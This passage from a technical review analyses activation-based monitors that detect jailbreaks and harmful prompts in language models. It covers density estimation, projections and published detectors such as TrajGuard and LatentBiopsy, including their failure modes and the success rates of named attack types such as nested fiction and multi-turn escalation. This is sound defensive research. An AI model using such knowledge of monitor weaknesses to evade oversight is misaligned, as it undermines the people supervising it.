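| 20 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.404 | 0.400 | 0.05 |

The last two rows are approximate, because their formulas hold in the limit of large d and omit corrections that could be about a nat. The first row is much more worrying, because even with the best bandwidth, the estimated log density of a new activation is on average 1,260 nats too low. With one recorded point it would be about 1,420 nats too low, so the other 9,999 points reduce the error by only about 160 nats. By comparison, the operator needs a score of 9.2 nats to overcome prior odds of one in 10,000.

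Projecting the activations to 10 dimensions raises α from about 0.002 to about 0.9 and makes it possible to estimate the density, as long as the projection preserves the difference the detector relies on.

### The score becomes a comparison of two nearest points

Biroli and Mézard study one density at a time, so what follows for a ratio is a deduction from their result. Much of the 1,260-nat error would cancel between the restricted and sanitised estimates, because both are too low for the same reason. Suppose that the two samples have the same size, that both estimates use the same bandwidth h, and that both are in the lowest regime at x. If D_p and D_q are again the distances to the nearest restricted and sanitised points, the score is approximately

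ŝ(x) ≈ (D_q² − D_p²) / 2h²

In the one-dimensional example, this expression held only for activations far outside the data, but here it also holds for typical activations. At a threshold of zero, the detector is a nearest-neighbour classifier that gives each input the label of the closest recorded activation. As before, the size of the score is an artefact of the bandwidth.

A nearest-neighbour classifier can still be useful if the two samples are far enough apart, but high dimensions add a lot of noise to the comparison. In the earlier bell-curve example, restricted activations have mean 2 and sanitised ones have mean 0. Suppose we add 4,095 coordinates that have the same standard Gaussian distribution in both samples. The true density ratio still has an AUROC of 0.92 because the extra coordinates carry no information.

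With 10,000 recorded points in each sample, D_q² − D_p² averages about 4 for restricted inputs and about −4 for sanitised ones. It also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of about 63, depending on which recorded points happen to lie nearest in the useless coordinates. A rough calculation from the same formulas gives an AUROC of only about 0.54. To bring it back to about 0.9, the mean activations for the two kinds of input would have to be roughly 8 standard deviations apart instead of 2.

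A very wide bandwidth does much better in this example. As h grows, every recorded point gets nearly the same weight, and the score approaches

ŝ(x) ≈ [average squared distance to sanitised points − average squared distance to restricted points] / 2h²

The squared length of x cancels in this difference, which leaves the same difference-in-means probe as the witness function with a dot-product kernel. Its AUROC here would be about 0.90, close to the best possible, because averaging over 10,000 points removes most of the noise. The bandwidth that best fits the densities can therefore be a bad choice for the detector. An operator with labelled held-out data should choose h by how well the score ranks those data.

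As the bandwidth h grows, the score shrinks towards zero, so it needs recalibrating before anyone can read it as evidence in nats. It also becomes unable to detect differences in spread or shape, and detecting those was the main reason to prefer a density ratio over a linear probe.

The median rule that Abdullaev and colleagues use for steering would set h to about 90 for data like these, far above both thresholds. At that width, their kernel method would be almost the same as the difference in means. Real activations form clusters, so the two methods may differ in practice, but the example gives one reason a kernel method might improve only modestly on a linear one.

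### The reply from low intrinsic dimension

These calculations assume that activations spread in all 4,096 directions. If they lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, a kernel estimate may need far fewer points. The number of dimensions of this surface is the intrinsic dimension of the data.

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Uniform Convergence of the Kernel Density Estimator Adaptive to Intrinsic Volume Dimension*, prove a result of this kind. They measure how fast the probability inside a small ball falls as its radius r shrinks. On a well-behaved surface with k dimensions, it falls as r^k, whatever the dimension of the surrounding space. Their volume dimension is essentially the largest exponent that works at every point. With the usual formula for the estimate, they bound its largest random error, up to logarithmic factors, by a constant times

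√(1 / (n · h^(2d − k)))

If the estimate divides by h^k instead of h^d, this becomes √(1/(n·h^k)), and the number of surrounding dimensions no longer affects the rate. An operator normally does not know k, but this may not matter for a ratio, because the normalising factor cancels when both estimates use the same bandwidth.

For k to equal the dimension of the surface, the theorem requires that the density on the surface be bounded and that the surface have no sharp corners and not touch itself. The theorem bounds the random error around a smoothed version of the density, but not the bias from smoothing, which can be large if the surface curves sharply within one bandwidth. If restricted and sanitised activations lie on different surfaces, the true ratio is zero or infinite almost everywhere, and the bandwidth determines the size of the estimated score.

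Kernel density estimation also becomes easier if the density varies along only a few coordinates. *Adaptive greedy algorithm for moderately large dimensions in kernel conditional density estimation* (Nguyen, Lacour and Rivoirard, 2021) presents a method whose error depends on the number of relevant coordinates instead of the total number, d. It gives each coordinate its own bandwidth and keeps that bandwidth wide wherever the density is flat. But a coordinate counts as irrelevant only if the density is constant along it near x, the point where the density is being estimated. There is no obvious reason to expect this for thousands of a model's coordinates.

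### Measurements on language models

Most estimates of intrinsic dimension compare each point's distances to its nearest neighbours. The TwoNN method divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest. If the data locally fill k dimensions evenly, the chance that this ratio exceeds z is z^(−k), so ratios close to 1 indicate a high dimension.

The published estimates of intrinsic dimension are low. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peak TwoNN values of about 19 to 22 in six models whose activations have between 768 and 2,048 coordinates. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) finds that the dimension of last-token activations peaks in the middle layers but is orders of magnitude below the number of coordinates, which was always above 3,500. *Geometry of Decision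 Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) studies 28 open models answering multiple-choice questions and also finds that the estimate rises and then falls across layers, with a clearer peak in the MLP outputs than in the residual stream. This is a problem for kernel detectors because probes often read the middle layers, where the estimates tend to be highest.

If the true dimension were about 20, the classical rule would require four billion points, far more than 10,000 activations. Biroli and Mézard's formula, however, gives a KL divergence of less than one nat for 10,000 points of Gaussian data in 20 dimensions. The classical rule ignores constants and the formula assumes a very simple density, so neither establishes whether 10,000 real activations would be enough.

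Schulte and Rügamer give strong reasons to doubt the estimates. In their simulations, the common estimators fell further below the true dimension as it rose, so an estimate of 20 could come from data with a much higher dimension. They also prove that a network layer cannot increase the intrinsic dimension if it stretches distances by no more than a fixed factor, and they argue that most networks meet this condition. Yet the estimates increase in early layers, so they cannot be tracking the true dimension even in relative terms.

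Strictly, a language model's activations have dimension zero, because there are only countably many finite token sequences and so only countably many possible activations. A distribution over countably many points also has no density, so a kernel detector always estimates a ratio of smoothed densities, and the bandwidth is part of the definition of that ratio. The more useful quantity is the number of dimensions the activations seem to fill at the scale of the bandwidth.

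Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates mostly reflect how evenly the variance spreads over different directions. In three language models, the estimated dimension rose and fell across layers together with an entropy measure of that spread. This matters for distance concentration too. For Gaussian data with unequal variances λ₁, …, λ_d, the relative variation of squared distance is √(2/d_eff), where

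d_eff = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

If a few directions account for most of the variance, d_eff is small and distances vary more than the 2.2% calculated above, but those directions may be unrelated to restricted content.

Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, show that estimates of intrinsic dimension depend strongly on the choice of texts. They recorded last-token activations from Qwen3-8B (d = 4,096) on 10,000 passages at a time, varying the number of different nouns the passages ended with from 1 to 10,000. An estimator that used fewer neighbours than there were passages per noun measured the variation within a single noun's cluster, while one that used more measured how the clusters of different nouns lie relative to one another. Nouns appeared to have a higher dimension than prepositions, but the order reversed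 when Osman and colleagues matched the number of distinct words and the number of passages per word.

In their check on the clusters, almost all of an activation's nearest neighbours in the early and middle layers ended in the same noun, provided enough passages shared that noun to fill a neighbourhood. For the most varied sets of passages, the share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the last layers. A last-token detector in the nearest-neighbour regime could therefore end up comparing final words. An input might score as restricted because the restricted sample contains a passage with the same last word and the sanitised sample does not. Pairing the texts so that both versions end in the same word would reduce this problem, as would averaging activations over tokens.

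An operator can test for the nearest-neighbour regime without estimating any dimension. For a held-out activation, the operator computes each recorded point's share of the kernel estimate, squares the shares and adds them up. The sum is 1 if a single point provides the whole estimate and 1/n if all n points contribute equally. Under Biroli and Mézard's theory, the sum averages 1 − m in the lowest regime, where m is the tail exponent. For 10,000 standard Gaussian points at d = 4,096 and the best-fitting bandwidth, this average is about 0.89, so the estimate effectively rests on 1.1 recorded activations.

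## Detectors that project activations before comparing densities

Densities are much easier to estimate after a projection from 4,096 dimensions to a few dozen, but the projection may discard the difference the detector needs. This risk applies to two published detectors of jailbreaks (prompts that try to bypass a model's safeguards). Representational Contrastive Scoring learns its projection from labelled examples, while TrajGuard uses principal component analysis (PCA), which ignores the labels and keeps the directions in which activations vary most. Both then compare an input with two estimated distributions in the projected space, though neither uses a kernel density estimate to do so.

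### What a projection can lose

Split each activation x into the part z that the projection keeps and the part u that it discards. Since p(x) = p(z)·p(u|z), and likewise for q, the log ratio is the sum of a term for z and a term for u given z. Averaging over restricted activations gives

KL before projection = KL after projection + average KL between p(u|z) and q(u|z)

None of these terms can be negative, so a projection can only lower the KL divergence or leave it unchanged. It leaves it unchanged if u, given z, has the same distribution in both samples. Discarding u can still lower the divergence when u has the same distribution in both samples on its own. For example, if one coordinate contains the class difference plus noise and another contains only the same noise, the second can't distinguish the classes by itself, but subtracting it from the first removes the noise.

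For example, suppose activations have two independent, normally distributed coordinates. The first has variance 100 and the same mean in both samples. The second has variance 1, and its mean is 3 units higher in the restricted sample. The KL divergence is 3²/2 = 4.5 nats, and the true ratio has an AUROC of 0.98. Pooling the two samples raises the variance of the second coordinate only to 3.25, so PCA to one dimension keeps the first coordinate. After this projection, the KL divergence is zero and the AUROC is 0.5, so no density estimator can recover the difference.

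This loss applies to the true densities, but projection may still improve the estimated score. In the earlier example with 4,095 useless coordinates, discarding them would raise the AUROC of the best-fitting kernel estimate from about 0.54 to nearly 0.92.

### Standardisation and whitening

Rescaling leaves the true ratio unchanged, and so does any other invertible map. A linear map y = Ax + b divides both densities by |det A|, which cancels in the ratio, and a similar cancellation occurs for smooth, nonlinear invertible maps. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) uses this property by training an invertible neural network on a mixture of the two samples and estimating the ratio from the network's outputs. Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* that such a map cannot bring two distant distributions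 any closer together, and the method did not work well on their problems.

A kernel estimate with the same bandwidth in every direction does change under rescaling, because it depends on straight-line distances. In the two-coordinate example, the first coordinate contributes on average 200 to the squared distance between two activations from the same sample, and the second contributes 2. With a bandwidth of 10, which matches the spread of the first coordinate, a recorded point 3 units away along the second contributes 96% as much as one at zero distance, so the estimate barely reflects the class difference. A bandwidth of 1 would capture the difference, but even at the centre of the data only about 8% of recorded points lie within one unit along the first coordinate. If there were three such coordinates, only about 0.05% of points would lie within one unit along all three.

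Standardisation divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. With a bandwidth of 1 in the new units, the recorded point 3 units away now contributes only 25%. Whitening also removes correlations between coordinates:

y = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean and Σ the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each coordinate and how each pair varies together. The straight-line distance between whitened points equals the Mahalanobis distance between the original ones, which measures each direction in units of its own spread:

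D(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y))

Whitening all 4,096 coordinates would be a mistake. It gives every direction a variance of 1, including directions that contain only noise, so distances vary by only 2.2%. It also requires a covariance matrix that the operator may be unable to estimate. A covariance matrix estimated from 2,000 activations has zero variance in at least 2,097 of the 4,096 directions, so it has no inverse. The standard remedy is shrinkage, which makes the matrix invertible by mixing it with a multiple of the identity matrix. But in the directions with zero estimated variance, the result reflects only the amount of shrinkage.

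Standardising before PCA rather than after it also changes which directions PCA keeps. In the example, both coordinates would then have variance 1, so PCA would not favour either.

### Which directions to keep

PCA makes sense if the classes differ along directions of high variance. It doesn't use the labels, so it can't fit accidental features of them.

A discriminant direction does use the labels. Fisher's version is

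w = Σ⁻¹ (μ_p − μ_q)

where μ_p and μ_q are the two sample means and Σ is the covariance within each class. In the example, it selects the second coordinate and keeps all 4.5 nats. More generally, this single direction preserves the whole KL divergence between any two normal distributions with the same covariance. But two classes give only one such direction, and none at all if the means are equal, as with Neyman and Pearson's spheres.

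Random projections use neither labels nor variances. They roughly preserve relative distances between points, so they are popular for nearest-neighbour search. However, they weaken a class difference that lies in one direction. If all directions have equal variance, a random projection from d to k dimensions keeps on average k/d of the KL divergence due to a difference in means. Projecting from 4,096 dimensions to 64 would reduce 4.5 nats to 0.07 on average. In the two-coordinate example, half of all random directions keep less than 0.045 nats.

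An operator can also search for the projection that best separates the samples. *Generative Ratio Matching Networks* (2018) describes a 2011 proposal by Sugiyama and colleagues to choose the linear projection that maximises a divergence between the projected samples, then estimate the ratio in the projected space. This recovers the original ratio if the ratio depends only on the projected coordinates. *Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) instead approximates the ratio by a product of one-dimensional functions, each along its own direction, adding one factor at a time. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) groups safe activations into clusters and selects a few coordinates for each cluster, rather than using a single global projection.

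*Hallucination as an Anomaly* (2026) compresses last-token activations with a two-layer network, which can learn a nonlinear projection, and trains the network together with a density model. The training objective rewards high density for factual answers and a gap in log density between factual and hallucinated ones. The first part alone could be misleading, because the network can raise the density simply by squeezing all its outputs together. This effect largely cancels in the gap, as it does in a density ratio.

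### Perfect separation of random labels

Any method that uses labels to choose a projection can find a spurious separation. Finding a direction w and an offset b such that w·x + b equals +1 for every restricted activation and −1 for every sanitised one means solving one linear equation per activation. If the activations have d dimensions, there are d + 1 unknowns, so with d + 1 or fewer activations a solution nearly always exists, whatever the labels. An operator with 2,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions could shuffle the labels at random and still separate the two groups perfectly. Even with 2(d + 1) activations, or 8,194 in this example, random labels can be perfectly separated half the time.

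Simple methods can also find differences that don't exist. Suppose two samples of 1,000 activations each come from the same standard Gaussian distribution in 4,096 dimensions. The sample means will still differ by chance, by about √(2 × 4,096 / 1,000) = 2.9. Projected onto the line between the means, the sampled activations appear to come from two bell curves 2.9 standard deviations apart, with a KL divergence of 4.1 nats and an AUROC of 0.98. On new activations, the same projection would have an AUROC of 0.5.

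The operator must test the projection on held-out data, ideally from sources not used for fitting. The operator must also fit the densities to different activations from those that determined the projection. Otherwise, the two density estimates will lie too far apart and the scores will be too extreme. Setting the threshold on held-out texts corrects the false-positive rate but not the exaggerated scores. As a check, the operator can repeat the whole procedure with shuffled labels, which should give a held-out AUROC close to 0.5.

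### Representational Contrastive Scoring

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) applies a learned projection to the activations of models that take both text and images. The detector uses the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model generates any output.

The method chooses a layer using 100 pairs of nearly identical benign and malicious prompts. For each layer, it computes the margin of a linear classifier, a measure of how tightly each class clusters, and the distance between the class means relative to the spread within each class. It then rescales these three measures and averages them. The combined score had a correlation above 0.8 with detection performance across the layers of two models. The margin alone would be weak evidence, since 200 points in 4,096 dimensions are almost always separable.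 The combined score was highest in the middle layers (14 to 16 of 32 in LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B), and unpaired prompts led to similar choices.

A three-layer network then maps the activation to 256 dimensions. Its training loss has two parts:

- The clustering part pulls examples from the same dataset together and pushes different datasets apart until they are a set distance from each other.
- The separation part pushes the average benign and average malicious outputs apart, also up to a set distance, and has five times the weight.

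There are two versions of the score. The Mahalanobis version fits a normal distribution to each training dataset, with shrinkage, and computes

s = distance to the nearest benign dataset − distance to the nearest malicious dataset

where each distance is the Mahalanobis distance to the dataset's mean. The nearest-neighbour version scales each projected activation to unit length and computes

s = distance to the 50th-nearest benign example − distance to the 50th-nearest malicious example

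The paper describes both as approximations to the log-likelihood ratio and claims that the Mahalanobis version always ranks inputs in the same order as the true ratio. This is not correct in general. For two normal distributions, the log ratio is

½ (D_benign² − D_malicious²) + ½ ln(|Σ_benign| / |Σ_malicious|)

The detector leaves out the squares and the last term, which can change how inputs rank. An input at distances 11 and 9.5 from the benign and malicious means scores 1.5, below an input at distances 3 and 1, which scores 2. The squared terms would give the first input 15.4 nats and the second 4, reversing the order. Leaving out the squares helps far from the data, however. If all datasets shared one covariance, the score could never exceed the largest distance between a benign and a malicious mean, however remote the input.

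The nearest-neighbour version has a similar problem. The detector uses the difference between the two distances, while a nearest-neighbour density estimate depends on their ratio. In 256 dimensions, a 10% difference between the distances would correspond to about 24 nats, so the density estimate would hardly be a credible measure of evidence either.

The training set had 1,000 benign and 1,000 malicious examples. The test set had 1,000 benign and 900 malicious ones from mostly different sources, including a type of attack that was absent from training. For LLaVA, the averages over 20 runs at layer 16, with single results for the other detectors, were:

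| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis version | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| Nearest-neighbour version | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| JailDAM with a second, malicious model | 0.915 | 93.4% | 24.4% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.901 | 79.9% | 16.8% |
| JailDAM | 0.789 | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| JailGuard | 0.778 | 86.0% | 35.3% |
| GradSafe | 0.754 | 96.9% | 64.9% |

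JailDAM measures how badly a network trained on benign inputs reconstructs a new input. Adding a second network trained on malicious inputs, and subtracting its error, raised the AUROC from 0.789 to 0.915. The input features stayed the same, so this is good evidence for modelling both classes. HiddenDetect also uses internal states, JailGuard perturbs the input and compares the model's answers, and GradSafe compares gradients.

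The comparison with GradSafe and JailGuard is not very fair, because GradSafe used four reference prompts and JailGuard needs no training. More importantly, the main comparison has no linear probe on the same activations, so we can't tell whether the contrastive score is better than this simplest alternative. The comparison does include a logistic classifier, but it used embeddings from a separate model and its AUROC was only 0.617.

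The false-positive rates are also far too high for deployment. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the Mahalanobis version had an AUROC of 0.981 at its best layer and a false-positive rate of 24%. The paper suggests a stricter threshold and argues that the high AUROC implies good detection at that threshold, but a high AUROC does not guarantee this, and the table gives no detection rate at 1% false positives.

The choice of token mattered a lot. Averaging over all tokens cut the nearest-neighbour version's AUROC at layer 16 from 0.977 to 0.727. McKenzie and colleagues found the opposite with their probes, so an operator should probably test both.

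The detector's accuracy also depends heavily on which attacks are in its training data. On conversations that become malicious gradually over several turns, its accuracy was 11.2% when it was trained without such examples. Adding five to ten of them improved it greatly.

### How much the learned projection helped

The same paper repeated the test with PCA and with no projection, for layer 16 of LLaVA and layer 20 of InternVL3-8B. The AUROCs were:

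| Projection | LLaVA, Mahalanobis | LLaVA, neighbour | InternVL, Mahalanobis | InternVL, neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.950 | 0.961 | 0.810 | 0.846 |
| PCA to 32 | 0.954 | 0.960 | 0.854 | 0.850 |
| PCA to 64 | 0.949 | 0.955 | 0.871 | 0.865 |
| PCA to 128 | 0.949 | 0.950 | 0.885 | 0.870 |
| PCA to 256 | 0.962 | 0.953 | 0.832 | 0.873 |
| Learned, 256 | 0.986 | 0.977 | 0.950 | 0.930 |

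Reducing LLaVA's activations to 32 dimensions with PCA barely hurt detection, so most of the usable class difference apparently lay in high-variance directions. The two-coordinate example shows what can happen, but it doesn't describe this model. The learned projection added only two or three points on LLaVA but much more on InternVL.

The Mahalanobis version without a projection had an AUROC of 0.81 on InternVL but an accuracy of 50.6%, about what a detector would get by flagging nearly everything. Its ranking was still informative, but the threshold chosen on the training sources did not work on the test sources.

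The learned network has about a million parameters and only 2,000 training examples, so overfitting is a serious concern. The gains on new sources show that some of what it learned generalizes. But results varied considerably between random seeds, which the paper attributes to having too many parameters for the data. For the nearest-neighbour version on LLaVA, the false-positive rate had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points.

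### TrajGuard

In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) monitor the model while it writes its answer. They argue that a jailbreak prompt can disguise a harmful request, but that the model's activations move towards those of openly harmful instructions once it starts to comply.

TrajGuard monitors eight layers. In each, it averages the activation over the last three tokens and uses PCA to reduce it to 64 dimensions. It fits one normal distribution to 8,000 benign instructions and another to 10,000 malicious ones, adding a small constant to the variances for stability. At step t, the score for layer l is the difference between the Mahalanobis distances to the two means:

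r(l, t) = D_benign(l, t) − D_malicious(l, t)

This is almost the same score as the Mahalanobis version above. (The paper's first definition omits the square roots, which would bring it closer to a log ratio, but its implementation details include them.) TrajGuard then smooths the score. It takes a truncated mean over the last eight tokens, which drops the most extreme values, averages over the eight layers to get r̄(t), and updates a running score:

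p(t) = 0.2 · r̄(t) + 0.8 · p(t − 1), starting from p(0) = 0

The threshold is the 99.5th percentile of running scores on benign text. If the score stays at or above it for three consecutive steps, generation pauses and a second-stage judge reads the prompt and the partial answer. By default, the judge is the monitored model itself, instructed to reply "safe" or "unsafe". An "unsafe" verdict ends the answer, while a "safe" verdict resets the running score to zero.

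Liu and colleagues tested 12 kinds of attack on 100 harmful requests, with GPT-4o deciding whether each attack had succeeded. The average success rates were:

| Model | No defence | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 9% | 10% |
| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 8% | 5% |

Qwen3Guard is a separate language model trained to recognise unsafe text. The comparison favours TrajGuard because Qwen3Guard was given only the prompt, while TrajGuard also had access to the answer as it was generated. The reported defence rate of 95% includes attacks that would have failed anyway. TrajGuard stopped about 92% of the attacks that would have succeeded.

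The density score would not be usable without the judge. On benign prompts with Vicuna-7B, it raised the false-positive rate by 18.4 percentage points alone and by 1.0 point with the judge. These increases add to the model's own refusals, which already affected 37% of the safe but sensitive-sounding prompts in XSTest, a standard test set. TrajGuard called the judge 0.47 times per query on those prompts, compared with 0.06 on ordinary instructions. A threshold at the 99.5th percentile limits false alarms at each step, but a 128-token answer has 128 chances for a false alarm. Liu and colleagues also fitted the distributions to instructions, although the detector scores answers. The threshold partly corrects for this mismatch.

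The density score works well for deciding when to call the judge. Calling the judge every 40 tokens without a density score gave the same increase in false positives but added 750 milliseconds per answer instead of 190. The remaining failures often seem to come from the judge. When Liu and colleagues used a judge fine-tuned on two difficult kinds of attack, attack success rates on Vicuna fell from 13% to 7% for encrypted requests and from 16% to zero for requests hidden in nested fiction. The density score must have flagged the attacks that the new judge stopped.

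For most attacks, detection took 18 to 33 generated tokens on average. Nested fiction took about 86. Some delay is inevitable with this much smoothing. After a sudden jump in r̄, the running score needs about three steps to cover half the distance and ten to cover 90%. Waiting for only one step above the threshold instead of three lowered the success rate of attacks on Vicuna from 5% to 2%, but the increase in false positives rose from 1.5 to 8.9 points. With five steps, these figures were 10% and 0.8 points. (The paper prints the success rates as 0.02% to 0.10%, but its main results show that these are fractions.)

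### A trajectory model for prompts

Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, uses a proper likelihood ratio over all tokens of the user's prompt. The method reduces each activation to 64 dimensions with PCA and fits a hidden Markov model to each class. Such a model treats the sequence of activations as switching between a few hidden states, here two, each with its own normal distribution. The score for a prompt of T tokens is

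s = (1/T) · [ln p_harmful(z₁, …, z_T) − ln p_benign(z₁, …, z_T)]

Doda trained this trajectory model and a last-token probe on plain harmful and benign prompts, then tested them on harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak templates. The trajectory model caught 236 of the 250 jailbreaks that the probe missed on Llama-3.1-8B, 106 of 118 on Mistral-7B and 310 of 328 on OLMo3-7B. Its false-positive rates on XSTest were 9.5%, 15% and 6%, in the same order, against 23%, 32.5% and 36% for the probe. Taking the probe's maximum over all tokens flagged every jailbreak and every benign prompt. Doda presents the trajectory model as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector.

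The probe first maps the activation to 64 dimensions, using weights learned from the labels. Doda also took the difference between the average activations for benign prompts and missed jailbreaks, and computed how much of its squared length each 64-dimensional space contained. The probe's space contained 2.4% to 3.5% and the PCA space 11.5% to 33.7%, while a random 64-dimensional space would contain about 1.6%. The probe was trained to recognise plain harmful prompts, and its projection discarded almost all of the difference between benign prompts and disguised harmful ones. Squared length is an imperfect measure of information because it ignores the noise in each direction, but the comparison shows how a supervised projection can fail on a new kind of input when PCA does not.

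### How many dimensions to keep

A larger k keeps more of the true difference but makes the densities harder to estimate. How quickly the estimation error grows with k depends on the density model. A normal distribution in 64 dimensions has 2,144 free parameters. If the data are normal, fitting it to n independent points gives an error of about 2,144/(2n) nats of KL divergence by the usual large-sample approximation, or 0.13 nats for TrajGuard's 8,000 benign instructions. For a kernel estimate with 10,000 Gaussian points, the earlier calculation gave an error of 0.6 nats in 20 dimensions and 14 nats in 100. An operator using kernels should therefore start with roughly 10 to 20 dimensions, far fewer than these detectors keep.

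Even a normal distribution becomes difficult to fit when k is large. In 256 dimensions it has 33,152 parameters. Two of the six training datasets in Representational Contrastive Scoring had fewer than 256 examples, so their covariance matrices had no inverse without shrinkage. This may explain why the Mahalanobis version on InternVL did worse with 256 principal components than with 128. On LLaVA, however, 256 was the best PCA setting, so no single k is best for every model.

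Extra dimensions don't help if the probe can't learn from its training data to use them well. Doda widened the probe's projection from 64 to 1,024 dimensions. Jailbreak detection rose from 72% to 78% on Llama, barely changed on Mistral, and fell from 64% to 56% on OLMo3.

The most reliable way to choose k is to try several values and compare their detection rates at the intended false-positive rate, using held-out sources and refitting the projection each time. The final test needs separate data, because results on the data used to choose k will overstate how well the chosen value performs.

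## Detectors that model only permitted activations

An operator with no restricted sample can still estimate q, the density of permitted activations, and flag any input where it is low. The score is then

a(x) = −ln q̂(x)

The operator sets the threshold on held-out permitted texts, as before. The main argument for such one-sided detectors is that restricted material keeps changing. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, argue that an attacker needs only one kind of prompt missing from the defender's examples, while legitimate use fills a fairly compact region that the defender can describe without any harmful examples.

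### LatentBiopsy

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, reduces each activation to a single angle. The method, LatentBiopsy, has four steps:

1. Record the last-token activations of 200 safe prompts at one layer.
2. Find their leading principal component c, scaled to length 1.
3. Compute the angle θ(x) = arccos(x·c / ‖x‖) for each activation and fit a normal distribution to the 200 angles.
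4. Score a new prompt by the negative log density of its angle, which rises with (θ − μ)²/σ², where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the safe angles.

The score treats deviations in both directions alike, which proved necessary because harmful prompts deviated in different directions in different models. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B, the angle averaged 67° for safe prompts and 103° for harmful ones. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, it averaged 101° for safe prompts and 75° for harmful ones.

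Llorente-Saguer tested the base, instruction-tuned and "abliterated" versions of each model. The abliterated versions had their weights edited to remove the tendency to refuse. The test used 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench, 520 held-out prompts from Alpaca (the instruction dataset that supplied the 200 safe prompts) and the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. Across the six models, the AUROC was 0.937 to 0.964 for harmful prompts against Alpaca prompts and 1.000 for harmful prompts against XSTest prompts. Abliteration changed the AUROC against Alpaca by at most 0.005, so the signal does not seem to depend on the model's ability to refuse.

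At a 90% detection rate, the reported precision implies a false-positive rate of 7% to 13% on ordinary prompts. For the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 model the rate was about 10%, whereas a normal distribution with the reported mean and spread would predict about 3%. The safe angles therefore have heavier tails than the fitted normal distribution, so an operator should set the threshold from held-out prompts rather than from the fit.

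The perfect XSTest result may mostly reflect wording, since AdvBench consists largely of commands and XSTest largely of questions. The separation was perfect at every layer of the Qwen3.5 models, including the earliest, where a model has done little processing. The angles for harmful prompts also had a standard deviation of only about 2°, compared with 15° for safe prompts. Llorente-Saguer thinks the most likely explanation is that AdvBench prompts share a narrow template.

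Both models have under a billion parameters and come from one developer, and the experiments included no jailbreaks. The number of safe prompts seems large enough for finding the direction c, since the AUROC exceeded 0.90 with about 100 of them. But all the ordinary prompts came from Alpaca, so the test doesn't measure how the detector would treat long documents, code or other languages. The choice of layer also relied on the harmful test prompts, although the AUROC varied by less than 0.08 between layers.

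### Clusters of sparse features

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* describes a much larger test on six models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters, using about 206,000 safe activations for each. The activations come from the last token of the model's own answer. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to re-express activations using few nonzero features, turns each activation into 16,384 features. A standard algorithm then groups the safe activations into 50 to 200 clusters.

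The method assumes that neighbouring activations share most of their active features, so that each cluster occupies few dimensions. In the five models with published figures, 18 to 41 dimensions accounted for 90% of the variance in a typical cluster. The paper builds two detectors on this idea:

- FreqMask-KM keeps the 25 to 400 features that are active most often on safe data. It assigns a new activation to the nearest cluster centre and adds up the absolute differences from that centre over the features it kept.
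- LearnedMask-LoRA learns a separate set of features for each cluster and scores an activation by how badly the autoencoder reconstructs it from them.

The paper compares these with five one-sided baselines that use the activations directly. The Mahalanobis baseline fits one normal distribution to the safe data and scores each activation by its distance from the mean. The Gaussian mixture fits a sum of 3 to 100 normal distributions and scores each activation by its negative log density. A kernel density estimate is a mixture with one equal component for every recorded point. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around most of the safe data. Deep SVDD trains a network to pull safe activations towards one centre, and CVDD trains one to pull them towards several.

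The unsafe inputs were harmful requests, toxic language and jailbreak attacks. Averaged over the five models with at least 8 billion parameters, the results were:

| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| LearnedMask-LoRA | 0.909 | 62% |
| FreqMask-KM | 0.904 | 47% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.903 | 61% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.893 | 48% |
| One-class SVM | 0.858 | 44% |
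| CVDD | 0.692 | 38% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.491 | 6% |
| Linear probe, trained on unsafe examples | 0.986 | 94% |

The sparse methods were barely better than the simple density models. The Gaussian mixture had the highest AUROC of any one-sided detector on Qwen3-8B (0.942) and GPT-oss-20B (0.925). The paper concludes that any successful detector must exploit local sparsity, either by design or implicitly. That conclusion seems too strong, since a single normal distribution has neither clusters nor sparse features and reached an AUROC of 0.893.

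According to the paper, training without unsafe examples lowers AUROC by 0.04 to 0.08. The difference looks much larger at a 5% false-positive rate, where the linear probe detected 94% of unsafe inputs and the best one-sided detector detected 62%. However, the probe had trained on the same categories of unsafe input, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would detect new ones.

On the smallest model, Qwen2-1.5B, no one-sided detector had an AUROC above 0.80, though the probe reached 0.98. LatentBiopsy did better on even smaller Qwen models, which is another reason to suspect that its harmful prompts were unusually easy to recognise.

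These detectors also needed unsafe examples for tuning, because their settings were chosen by AUROC, which is calculated from both safe and unsafe examples. With 100 clusters on Qwen3-8B, FreqMask-KM had an AUROC of 0.38 when it kept 50 features and 0.915 when it kept 200. On Ministral-8B, going from 50 clusters to 100 lowered the AUROC from 0.914 to 0.768. An operator with only permitted data would have no obvious way to tell good settings from bad ones.

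### Why low density is not risk

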